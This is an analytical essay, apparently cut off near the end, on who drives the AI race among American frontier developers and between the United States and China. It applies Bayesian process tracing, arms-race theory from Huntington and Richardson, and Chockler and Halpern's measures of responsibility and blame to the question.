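# Who is driving the AI race, and how evidence can decide

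## The rival claims about who drives the AI race

The "AI race" usually means the competition to build more powerful artificial intelligence, among a small number of mostly American companies and between the United States and China. Politicians, executives and researchers disagree about who drives it. Many American officials and technology executives say that China's ambitions force the United States to hurry. Chinese commentators say that the US government is driving the race. Several researchers think that the companies are mostly racing one another, and some doubt that there is a single race. Most of those blamed say they are moving fast because others are.

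To claim that a particular government or developer drives the AI race is to claim that it makes others go faster than they would have gone without it. An actor can be first, be ahead, or talk constantly about a race without making others go faster.

### The actors and the basic terms

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek became famous abroad in late January 2025, when it released a model that many Americans took as proof that their country was falling behind. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet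 satellite of 1957 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*).

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their models, depends on advanced chips. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022. The Freedom Frequency's November 2026 essay *America and China* puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, and the American frontier developers' lead over their Chinese counterparts at six to nine months.

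Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, let each contributor define the term. Most described a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and implies broad application across society, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. "Superintelligence" usually means AI well beyond human ability, though the White House now uses the word for AI more broadly.

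### Six attributions

- Beijing's ambitions force the United States to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake. People who hold this view do not think that they started anything: if an authoritarian state is going to build AGI, a democracy that dawdles hands it lasting military and economic power.

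- Washington drives and Beijing responds. In September 2026 Chinese experts said that the Americans who want to slow AI down and the Americans who refuse to do so share one purpose, to contain China's AI and preserve American technological hegemony; the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried the argument in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), drawing on the Chinese party newspaper *Global Times*. On this account China pursues its own development, and what looks like racing is an answer to American pressure.

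- American companies race one another and use China as the justification. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies". They accept that the two countries are rivals in AI, but they see no sign of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI.

- One company set the pace and the others had to match it. The journalist Madhumita Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, comes close to this view when she traces a race-like dynamic to the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic. The blame falls on OpenAI if the pace dates from before the split, and on Anthropic if it dates from Anthropic's more recent lead; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being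 ahead also accelerates the field".

- The structure of the competition drives everyone, and no actor does. Miles Brundage, one of the contributors to the RAND collection, argues that fierce rivalry gives companies and countries alike a reason to cut corners on safety and security. Every participant could sincerely prefer a slower pace and still find that slowing down alone would only cost it its place.

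- There is no single race, or there are several with different goals. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, says that American companies pour money into data centres to create AGI while Chinese developers race along other axes, namely "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

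Many people hold more than one of these views. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he also warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads him as committed to racing because others will go ahead regardless. Someone could cite that reading to blame Anthropic, because it describes a choice, or to blame the structure, because it describes a company that sees no alternative.

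Writers also disagree about the direction of cause. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among around five companies and one between the superpowers. He expects that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the American companies' need to behave ruthlessly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the influence runs the other way, with the race between companies shaping a public story about China. Both accounts could be partly right if each race intensifies the other, but they suggest different starting points for policymakers.

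### What depends on the answer

The rival claims lead to different advice about who should slow down and by how much. Someone who thinks Beijing forces the pace will want the United States to slow by no more than its lead. Amodei (2026) reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower progress. He argues that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. If the lead is six to nine months, as estimated, American companies could slow by no more than six to nine months in total under this rule.

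It is unclear how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she writes, the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. According to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser, wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. The lack of a clear answer is a problem for this plan, because someone has to be able to tell when the lead is large enough.

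If American companies are chiefly racing one another, the lead over China matters much less, and a law binding a few firms in one country could slow the race without China's agreement. If a single company sets the pace, its restraint alone might let the others ease off, at least until one of them took its place. If the structural claim is right, leading by example holds little promise, because a developer that slows alone falls behind and changes little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames competition for market share and investors' money, and looks to regulation to change the incentives. Amodei's own plan addresses several of these diagnoses. Under it, Anthropic unilaterally admits outside evaluators, companies in democracies coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

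Who drives the race also affects whether Beijing would match American restraint. If Chinese effort is a response to Washington, it should ease when American pressure eases. If China's leaders want AGI first for reasons of their own, they would use an American pause to catch up. And if the two countries pursue different goals, China may have no comparable effort to slow. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) imagines Xi Jinping telling an American president who fears runaway AI to do something about it himself.

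The leaders' public positions don't settle who is driving the race. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump rejected any global regulation that would "control or stifle" AI. Xi Jinping had said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports both remarks, but neither leader was addressing what he would do if the other slowed down.

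A mistaken claim about who is driving the race may also become true because people act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold. Chinese speed would then look like proof that the Americans had been right all along. Chinese conduct from before an American acceleration is therefore better evidence of Beijing's independent aims than the same conduct afterwards.

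### How evidence separates rival claims

Historians and political scientists can't rerun a single episode, such as the outbreak of a war, to explain it. Many use process tracing, which compares explanations of a case by closely studying evidence from within it. Fairfield and Charman's *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* describes the central step as asking which hypothesis makes the evidence more expected, and by how much.

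The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if one claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the rival claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the size of the revision. In its odds form, with H₁ and H₂ for the two claims and E for the evidence, it reads:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

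The odds that an explanation is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The political scientist Andrew Bennett gives an example in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*. Somebody begins 40 per cent confident in an explanation, which is odds of 2 to 3. The evidence would turn up 20 per cent of the time if the explanation were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Finding the evidence moves the odds to 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent.

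Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the relative odds of two claims. Suppose that the United States and China both spend more on AI this year than last. That is about equally probable under each of the six attributions, so the fact alone doesn't favor any of them, however large the sums.

Bennett's example is a smoking-gun test. Passing it strongly supports a claim, but failing it weakens the claim only slightly, because the evidence was unlikely to surface even if the claim were true. In a hoop test, a true claim should almost always pass, so failing all but rules it out, while passing only keeps it under consideration. The table starts from 40 per cent confidence in both cases. The figures for the hoop test are invented to show the pattern.

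| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after finding it | Confidence after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gun (Bennett's figures) | 20% | 5% | 73% | 36% |
| Hoop (invented figures) | 95% | 60% | 51% | 8% |

The claim that Beijing's ambitions made the United States hurry has to pass a hoop test: the Americans who made the decisions must have expected something from China at the time. If their private papers showed no interest in China until after the decision, the claim would be seriously weakened. If the papers mentioned China often, the claim would remain plausible, but China might still have been one worry among several. For the claim that companies race one another, a smoking gun would be an internal message moving a model's release forward because a named competitor was about to launch. Few such messages ever become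 public, even if the practice is common, so the lack of one proves little.

The hoop test and the smoking-gun test are both approximations. In the scheme Collier (2011) presents in *Understanding Process Tracing*, failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but he adds that researchers should not treat the categories rigidly. Bennett withdraws his earlier statement that passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to confirm an explanation. There may be a better explanation that nobody has considered, some evidence is always unavailable, and observers make measurement errors.

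Evidence that fits a claim can still count against it if it fits a rival claim better. If Beijing announced a large AI programme a week after Washington announced one, Beijing's announcement would fit the view that China is ambitious. But it might better fit the view that China is responding to Washington. If so, and if we were comparing only those two views, the announcement would make it more likely that Washington is driving the race.

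Repetition can also mislead, because ten newspapers that quote the same speech supply only one piece of evidence. But three independent pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together multiply the odds by eight.

The numbers are mostly judgement. Fairfield and Charman caution in an earlier article, *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, that qualitative researchers cannot specify these probabilities unambiguously. The arithmetic is still a useful check on overconfidence. Bennett calculates that a scholar whose confidence in a theory rises from 40 to 95 per cent because of some evidence must think that evidence about 28 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Very few documents about the AI race could provide evidence that strong.

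The simple form of the calculation also assumes that only one claim can be true, but some of the six attributions can be true together. In a 2019 note, Collier recommends the work of Sherry Zaks, who distinguishes competing explanations from compatible ones. The problem goes away if the comparison is worded so that only one side can be right. For example, "the companies did it" and "China did it" can both be true. If the claims are instead "rivalry among American companies added more speed than fear of China did" and "fear of China added more", exactly one is true unless they added the same amount.

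Public evidence is also scarcer for China than for the United States. American policymaking leaves a record of open hearings and published comments. Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of rules, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out. A secret Chinese decision to race for AGI would probably leave no public document, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that no such decision exists. Money, chips and construction are harder to hide, so their absence would be stronger evidence.

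## What counts as a race, and what counts as driving one

Two competitors are racing if each goes faster because of what the other does or what it expects the other to do. Some of what people call the AI race may not meet this condition. Companies and countries can be rivals for years without speeding each other up, and they can speed up at the same time for reasons unrelated to their rivalry. Political scientists faced the same difficulty when they studied arms races.

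### Rivalry, competition and parallel growth

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalition of states". The increase has to result from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Huntington doesn't count it as racing when a government builds weapons to help an industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it believes it needs a certain force whatever anyone else does. His example is the United States Navy, which expanded in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without regard to any other power.

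Colin Gray's 1971 article "The Arms Race Phenomenon" uses a looser definition, which requires two or more parties that see themselves as adversaries, arm quickly, and shape their forces with attention to one another's past, present and expected behaviour. Gray adds in the article's opening, reproduced in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, that the parties need not be states. For example, two rival militias, the Ulster Volunteers and the Irish Volunteers, armed against each other between 1910 and 1914.

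The two definitions apply to AI differently. Huntington thought a "general" arms race among many powers was a fallacy, because either the powers weren't reacting to each other at all or the race was the sum of several two-sided antagonisms. On his view, someone who claims that five AI companies are racing is making ten separate claims, one for each pair, and some may be false. Gray's definition covers companies and allows more than two in the same race.

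Two countries can be rivals without either changing its pace. According to Huntington, the French navy stayed at roughly two-thirds the strength of the British from the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s, although the two countries fought several wars in that time. That balance ended in 1841, when France suddenly raised its number of seamen almost to the British level. Hostile speeches in Washington and Beijing likewise establish a rivalry, but establishing a race requires evidence that somebody has changed their effort.

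Ordinary market competition is harder to separate from racing, because companies watch and react to each other in both. For the AI race, the reaction that matters is a change in the speed of development. A company that cuts its prices because a competitor did is reacting, but the cut doesn't bring a more powerful model any closer. Suppose a company plans to begin training its next model in June, because its chips arrive then and it expects customers to pay for the result. That is ordinary competition, but it becomes racing if the company rents extra chips and begins in March because it has heard that a competitor will begin in April. Most real decisions probably contain some of both. Huntington, who listed thirteen arms races since 1840, conceded that a race is a matter of degree and that people would disagree about particular cases.

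Parallel growth is easiest to mistake for a race when technology moves fast. Barry Buzan, as summarised in another Perlego extract, offers three models of why states arm, based on competition between states, domestic politics and what he calls the technological imperative. In the third, states keep modernising their forces because technology keeps advancing and a potential rival might get ahead. This can look like arms racing even if no other pressure exists. Buzan would reserve the term "arms racing" for extreme cases, but he warns that rapid innovation blurs the line between racing and the normal renewal of forces.

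Innovation in AI is very rapid. A published technique or a cheaper generation of chips could lead every developer to train larger models in the same year, even if none of them were reacting to the others. But Buzan's imperative is a mixed case, because a state that modernises out of fear of what a rival might do is responding to an expected move, and to that extent it is racing.

The kind of goal matters too. Huntington distinguishes absolute goals, such as a navy of a certain size whatever others have, from relative ones, such as parity or superiority. If every state had absolute goals, he argues, arms races would be impossible. A company that wants to build AGI has an absolute goal, and a company that wants to build it first has a relative one. But stated goals are weak evidence. Huntington thought that a state with rivals usually announces an absolute goal to hide, from them or from itself,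 how much superiority it wants. The same caution applies to China's claim that it is simply pursuing its own development and to an American company's claim that it is simply following its mission.

### How the definition can decide the finding

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a seemingly decisive result on whether arms races lead to war. He examined 99 disputes between states. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

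Other researchers could not reproduce this. Critics including Paul Diehl (1983) objected that Wallace had never published his measure of an arms race in full. As Wallace described it, the measure might also have registered a build-up by one side alone, which isn't a race. Most of the support came from the two world wars, because Wallace counted each pair of enemies as a separate case, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way. When Diehl recoded the cases, the relationship almost disappeared.

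Susan Sample (1997) then tried several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. When she applied Diehl's measure to all the disputes between major states, the relationship reappeared, but it was far weaker than in Wallace's study.

| Study | Disputes with an arms race | Wars among them | Disputes without one | Wars among them | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) | 12.9 |
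| Diehl (1983) | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample (1997), one test | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) | 2.6 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio for these counts. In Wallace's data, an arms race had preceded 88 per cent of the disputes that became wars and 7 per cent of those that did not, a ratio of about 13. In Diehl's data the ratio is below 2, so learning that two states in a dispute had been in an arms race would less than double the odds of war.

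Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their percentages are fairly close, but Diehl had only thirteen disputes with an arms race, and one war fewer would have cut his 23 per cent to 15. The gap he found between disputes with and without an arms race could easily be chance. If arms races and war were unrelated, a gap as large as Sample's would turn up only about three times in ten thousand. But her result is an association, and hostility could produce it even if arms races did nothing to cause war, because states that expect to fight each other have reasons both to arm and to fight.

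Studies of the AI race could go wrong in the same ways. If American spending on AI rises steeply and Chinese spending doesn't respond, a measure based on the two countries' combined spending will show a race when only one side is building up. An analyst could just as easily count one event several times. If DeepSeek's January 2025 release alarmed six American companies, for example, the analyst could record six separate reactions to China.

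### Whether there is an AI arms race, and where it would end

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished talk of an AI race from an actual race and thought both were dangerous, because either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that there was an AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and he thought military spending on it was too small to meet the usual definitions of an arms race. He still worried that armed forces that believed in a race would not test their systems thoroughly enough.

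Scharre wrote before ChatGPT was released, and his objection is mainly about armed forces. It doesn't settle whether companies are racing to build AGI, since companies can push one another to move faster without building weapons.

More recently, Sam Roggeveen has objected to the word "race" itself. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he complains that the metaphor implies a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive advantage for the winner. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Wang expects Chinese developers to follow closely, and notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Roggeveen replies that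 getting the bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, though it is less clear that coming second or third mattered as much in the Cold War. He concludes that whether AI is a race depends on how powerful a weapon it turns out to be and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival.

Wang's argument is mostly about what winning would be worth. It doesn't show that nobody is racing, because people also race for prizes they overvalue. If Wang is right and the American developers don't believe him, they could still be racing even though winning would be worth very little.

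The choice of finish line also changes who is in the race. If it is AGI, the competitors are mostly the American frontier developers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that Chinese companies discuss AGI less, with exceptions including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. If the finish line is adoption, Alibaba is one of the leaders, because developers around the world build on its freely downloadable Qwen models. Its main competitor there may be Meta, whose Llama models are now less popular than Qwen. Adoption in the physical world adds companies that have little to do with AGI, such as the robotaxi operators Waymo and WeRide.

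If the race is for military use of AI, the competitors are armed forces, and the frontier developers take part mainly as suppliers. If it is for market share, the two governments matter much less, and a cheap Chinese model might worry an American company more than a powerful one would.

Competitors with different goals may not be able to race each other. Huntington thought a power with only a navy and a power with only an army could not have an arms race, because "no one can match divisions against battleships". But he allowed for races between unlike forces that are built to fight each other, such as bombers and air defences. American chip restrictions and Chinese efforts to do more with fewer chips could be related in this way, even if the two countries want different things from AI.

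That Chinese work does little to show whether China has a different goal or the same goal and fewer chips. Brookings attributes it partly to policy and partly to necessity, since export controls and smaller budgets prevent Chinese companies from matching American compute. A company that wanted AGI as much as any American developer, but couldn't buy enough chips, would also work on efficiency. Heavy investment in humanoid robots and AI smartphones is somewhat better evidence of a different goal, because a developer short of chips and determined to reach AGI would have less reason to spend on them.

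### Five senses of driving

Someone who says that OpenAI or China drives the race could mean at least five different things.

People who say that an actor is driving a race could mean that it started the race. Huntington's term for the starter is the challenger, meaning the state whose first increase in arms upsets the existing balance. He uses the term to mark where action and reaction begin, not to judge whether the increase was wise. The challenger is usually the weaker side and usually wants at least parity. Huntington thought the first move was seldom hard to find, because it tends to involve a major policy change that the state announces publicly. In AI, the first move is hard to find. It could reasonably be Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, the launch of OpenAI in 2015, or OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the choice affects who counts as the initiator.

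An actor can also set the pace without being the strongest. In the 1850s Britain had far more sailing warships and more industry than France, but France set the technical pace, first with steam warships and then with ironclads. France laid down its first four ironclads in 1858, and Britain did not launch one until December 1860. The Royal Navy's traditional policy was never to introduce a ship that would make its own fleet obsolete, and to catch up quickly if another navy did. By 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen.

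A country can speed up a race by overreacting to its rival. In 1909 the British government ordered four extra battleships because it suspected, wrongly, that Germany was building more warships than it had announced. Germany was the challenger in that race, but those four ships resulted from a British mistake. Huntington thought the challenged side's first response was in many respects the most critical moment of a race, because it does much to decide whether war, a long race or neither will follow.

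Some actors mainly supply a justification for what others do. In 1887 Bismarck used General Boulanger's campaign for a larger French army to get an expansion of the German army approved. Some people who say that China drives American AI development may mean only that it serves as a justification in American politics. That leaves open whether the Americans would have acted differently without China to point to, and whether the driver is the one who supplies the justification, as Boulanger did, or the one who chooses to use it, as Bismarck did.

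Others supply the means to race. According to a history of the arms trade excerpted on Perlego, largely the same private companies armed the rivals Chile and Argentina as well as the powers of East Asia in the late nineteenth century. Chile and Argentina paid with foreign loans, so their creditors could press for a peaceful end to the race. Japan paid for its build-up by raising taxes at home. In AI, the means come from chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, and sometimes from an unwilling competitor. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, used its models' outputs on a large scale to train their own, a technique called distillation. Brookings thinks this explains only part of Chinese progress.

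### Causes that were each enough

The usual test of a causal claim is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. In a race between two sides, both usually meet it, because the second would have had nothing to respond to if the first had not moved, and the first would have been building up alone if the second had not responded. Each can truthfully say that there would be no race without the other, which may be part of why so many of those accused of driving the AI race say they are only responding.

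The but-for test fails if there were several causes and each was enough by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern use the example of a candidate who wins an election by eleven votes to none. No single vote changed the result, so the but-for test wrongly implies that none of the voters caused the victory.

Their solution is to ask how much else would have to change before one voter's choice did make the difference. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed, then:

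$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

In the eleven-to-nothing election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter's switch could change the winner. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the vote had been six to five, each of the six winning voters would score 1. Anyone who was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, each release a powerful model in the same month, and any one of the releases would have been enough to make the rest of the industry speed up. Without A's release, the rest of the industry would still have sped up because of B's and C's, so A's release fails the but-for test. B's and C's fail it for the same reason. But if we remove B's and C's releases, whether the rest of the industry speeds up depends on A's. That required two changes, so k is 2 and A scores 1/3, as do B and C.

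The result depends on how many releases the industry needed to see before it reacted.

| Releases needed to make the rest speed up | Other changes before A's is decisive (k) | Score for each laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

The scores in the last row add up to three, so these scores are not shares of a total. They also don't measure how much anyone sped up the race. A laboratory that alone brought the others forward by a week scores 1, while one of three laboratories that would each have brought them forward by two years on its own scores only 1/3. The second laboratory is probably the more important driver for policy.

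Timing also affects who counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If we describe the case only as one in which either throw is enough to break the bottle, each child gets a score of 1/2. If we also include whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy is the only cause and Billy gets 0. By the same logic, a laboratory that releases a model a week before an equally alarming rival release could count as the sole cause of the reaction, even though stopping it would have delayed the reaction by only a week. Replaceability, or how far other developers would have filled the gap, is a separate question.

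In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that whether one thing causes another depends on the model used to describe the situation, and that two similar models can give opposite answers. If the modeller leaves out a factor, it can't count as a cause. For example, smoking can't count as a cause of someone's lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. Similarly, investors can't count as drivers of the AI race in a model that contains only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China. Halpern thinks it is an advantage that his definition moves the argument to the choice of model. That seems right for AI, where much of the disagreement is about which actors and pressures to include.

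A more serious difficulty is that Halpern restricts his definition to models without feedback, in which one thing can affect another but the second can't affect the first, and a race consists of feedback. He notes that choosing different variables can often remove the feedback. For a race, the natural choice is to date the variables. OpenAI's effort in 2024 can affect Google's in 2025, which can affect OpenAI's in 2026, but later efforts can't affect earlier ones. A claim that "OpenAI drives the race" then has to specify whose acceleration OpenAI caused, and when. Google could have driven one step and OpenAI the next.

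With dates attached, the five senses of driving give quite different results. An initiator is a but-for cause if nobody else was about to move. If the pace-setter drops out, the others may slow only to the runner-up's speed, so a leader with a close competitor contributes little. A strong reaction is decisive for the speed it adds beyond what a more moderate one would have added. A justification for a decision that was already final scores 0. In 1893 the German government pointed to both French and Russian expansion to justify its own. If either alone would have been enough to pass the army bill, and the bill would have failed with neither, France and Russia score 1/2 each. A supplier's score depends on whether the buyer had an alternative. An irreplaceable chipmaker scores 1 for the speed its chips make possible, but one of four investors who would each have paid for everything scores 1/4.

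### Causing a race and being to blame for it

A state can cause a race even if all it wants is safety. Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off although nobody wanted to attack. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help repair or exploit them.

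So somebody can cause a race without having bad intentions, and without being to blame, at least as Chockler and Halpern use the word. They define an actor's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks he is equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

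Suppose a laboratory is considering a release and doesn't know what its competitors are planning. It thinks there is an even chance that it alone would set off an acceleration, which would give it a score of 1, and an even chance that two others are about to do the same, which would give it 1/3. Its degree of blame for going ahead is the average, 2/3. This remains true even if both competitors turn out to have had releases ready, because blame depends on what the laboratory knew when it made the decision.

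Whether ignorance is an excuse can depend on what a person should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for the patient's death is zero if judged by what the doctor believed, but may be high if judged by what the doctor should have known. The same distinction applies to leaders who cause a race by accident. Admiral Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet before the First World War, could not have claimed that he didn't expect to alarm Britain, because he foresaw a "danger zone" in which the British might attack the fleet before it was strong enough. He hoped that diplomacy would keep them calm until that period had passed.

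Rivals also learn about a state from its build-up. In another extract in Perlego, Charles Glaser argues that a build-up that brings large military advantages is likely to look malign, because a greedy state is more likely than a security-seeking one to need them. A state that is already stronger therefore has a reason to hold back, and its restraint should be credible because it could clearly have won. If this applies to AI, the side with several times as much compute is better placed than its rival to show that its intentions are defensive. But the argument assumes that the rival can see the restraint. It also assumes that a single government decides how fast to go, which fits American AI companies poorly.

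Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave an actor's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions of responsibility and blame. They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible and to blame, by those definitions, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that a moral judgement would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. A moral judgement of Anthropic would have to do the same. Amodei has conceded that being ahead accelerates the field, so his company can hardly say that it doesn't foresee the effect. Its defence has to be that staying behind would have been worse, and whether that is true depends on what the other developers would have done in its absence.

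## How action and reaction can be told apart in data

Two developers that speed up together may be responding to each other, or each may have reasons of its own. Political scientists and economists have tried for decades to separate these possibilities statistically, mostly using data on military budgets. They usually start from a model by the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson.

### Richardson's model

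Let x and y be the amounts that two rivals put into their build-ups. Richardson's equations describe how fast each amount changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The term ky is the first rival's reaction to the second, and k measures how strong it is. The term −ax is the burden of cost, which grows with the build-up and slows it down. The constant g covers the motives the first rival would have even if the second did not exist. In the other equation, l, b and h have the same roles for the second rival. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) calls the three terms reaction, fatigue and grievance. For an AI company, a would depend on factors such as the price of chips, and g on the revenue it expects from customers.

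The rivals are racing if k and l are both above zero. If only l is above zero, the first rival makes the second go faster but does not react to it.

Suppose that a and b both equal 1, and compare three pairs of rivals:

- In the reacting pair, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 2.
- In the independent pair, k and l are 0, and g and h are 4.
- In the one-way pair, the first rival ignores the second (k is 0 and g is 4), but the second reacts to the first (l is 0.5 and h is 2).

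A rival's build-up stops changing when the burden of its cost equals its reaction to the other rival plus its own motives. For the reacting pair, x = 0.5y + 2 and y = 0.5x + 2, so both settle at 4. The independent and one-way pairs also settle at 4 and 4. Someone who knows only the levels can't tell whether either rival is reacting to the other, or which one is.

The pairs come apart when one rival's own motives fall by 2.

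| Pair | At first | After g falls by 2 | After h falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting | 4 and 4 | 1.33 and 2.67 | 2.67 and 1.33 |
| Independent | 4 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| One-way | 4 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 2 |

When g falls, the second rival cuts back in the reacting pair and the one-way pair, but stays at 4 in the independent pair. When h falls, the one-way pair behaves like the independent pair, because its first rival doesn't react to the second. A study of whether American companies drive Chinese ones therefore needs a change that begins with the American companies, since a change that begins in China tests whether Chinese companies drive American ones.

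The example also shows how much one member of a pair drives the other. If the second member of the reacting pair disappeared, the first member's effort would settle at 2 rather than 4, so half of its effort is due to its rival. In the independent pair, the first member's effort would stay at 4.

The effects of even a clean change take time to appear. If one unit of time is a year, the reacting pair's budgets are 2.70 and 3.73 a year after g falls by 2, and the independent pair's are 2.74 and 4. The second member of the reacting pair has made only a fifth of its eventual cut by then, and a 7 per cent error in measuring its budget could hide the difference.

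The rivals in Richardson's model respond mechanically. Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that they make no choices, so they cannot look ahead or hold back in the hope that the other side will do the same.

### Why reaction is hard to estimate

The worked example was easy because we knew that only one rival's motives had changed. Real data don't tell us this. If the build-ups fell to 1.33 and 2.67, the cause could be a cut of 2 in the first rival's motives followed by a reaction. But two independent rivals would reach the same levels if their motives happened to fall by 2.67 and 1.33. Statisticians call this the identification problem. Several explanations fit the same figures equally well, and collecting more figures of the same kind doesn't help us choose between them.

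The usual solution is to find something that affects one side directly and the other only through the first side's response. Dunne and Smith (2010), in *Military Expenditure and Granger Causality*, describe the difficulty of doing this for military spending and national output, which may each affect the other. Researchers would need a threat that changed military spending without directly changing output, and an economic event that changed output without directly changing military spending. Dunne and Smith concede that such variables may be hard to find.

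In AI, a flood at one company's data centre would probably be a suitable test, because it would slow that company without giving anyone a separate reason to speed up or slow down. American export controls are less suitable. They make compute more expensive for Chinese developers but also give Beijing its own reason to pay for domestic chips, so they change costs and motives at once. A pause caused by a fault in a developer's own systems would be a better test than export controls, unless the fault also alarmed its competitors.

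Common causes are one case of the same problem. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to test whether a country spent a larger share of its output on its armed forces when others nearby spent more. They controlled for wars, population, democracy and other influences. For 103 of the countries, they also measured spending by the whole "security web", the neighbours and regional powers, friendly or hostile, that affect a country's security.

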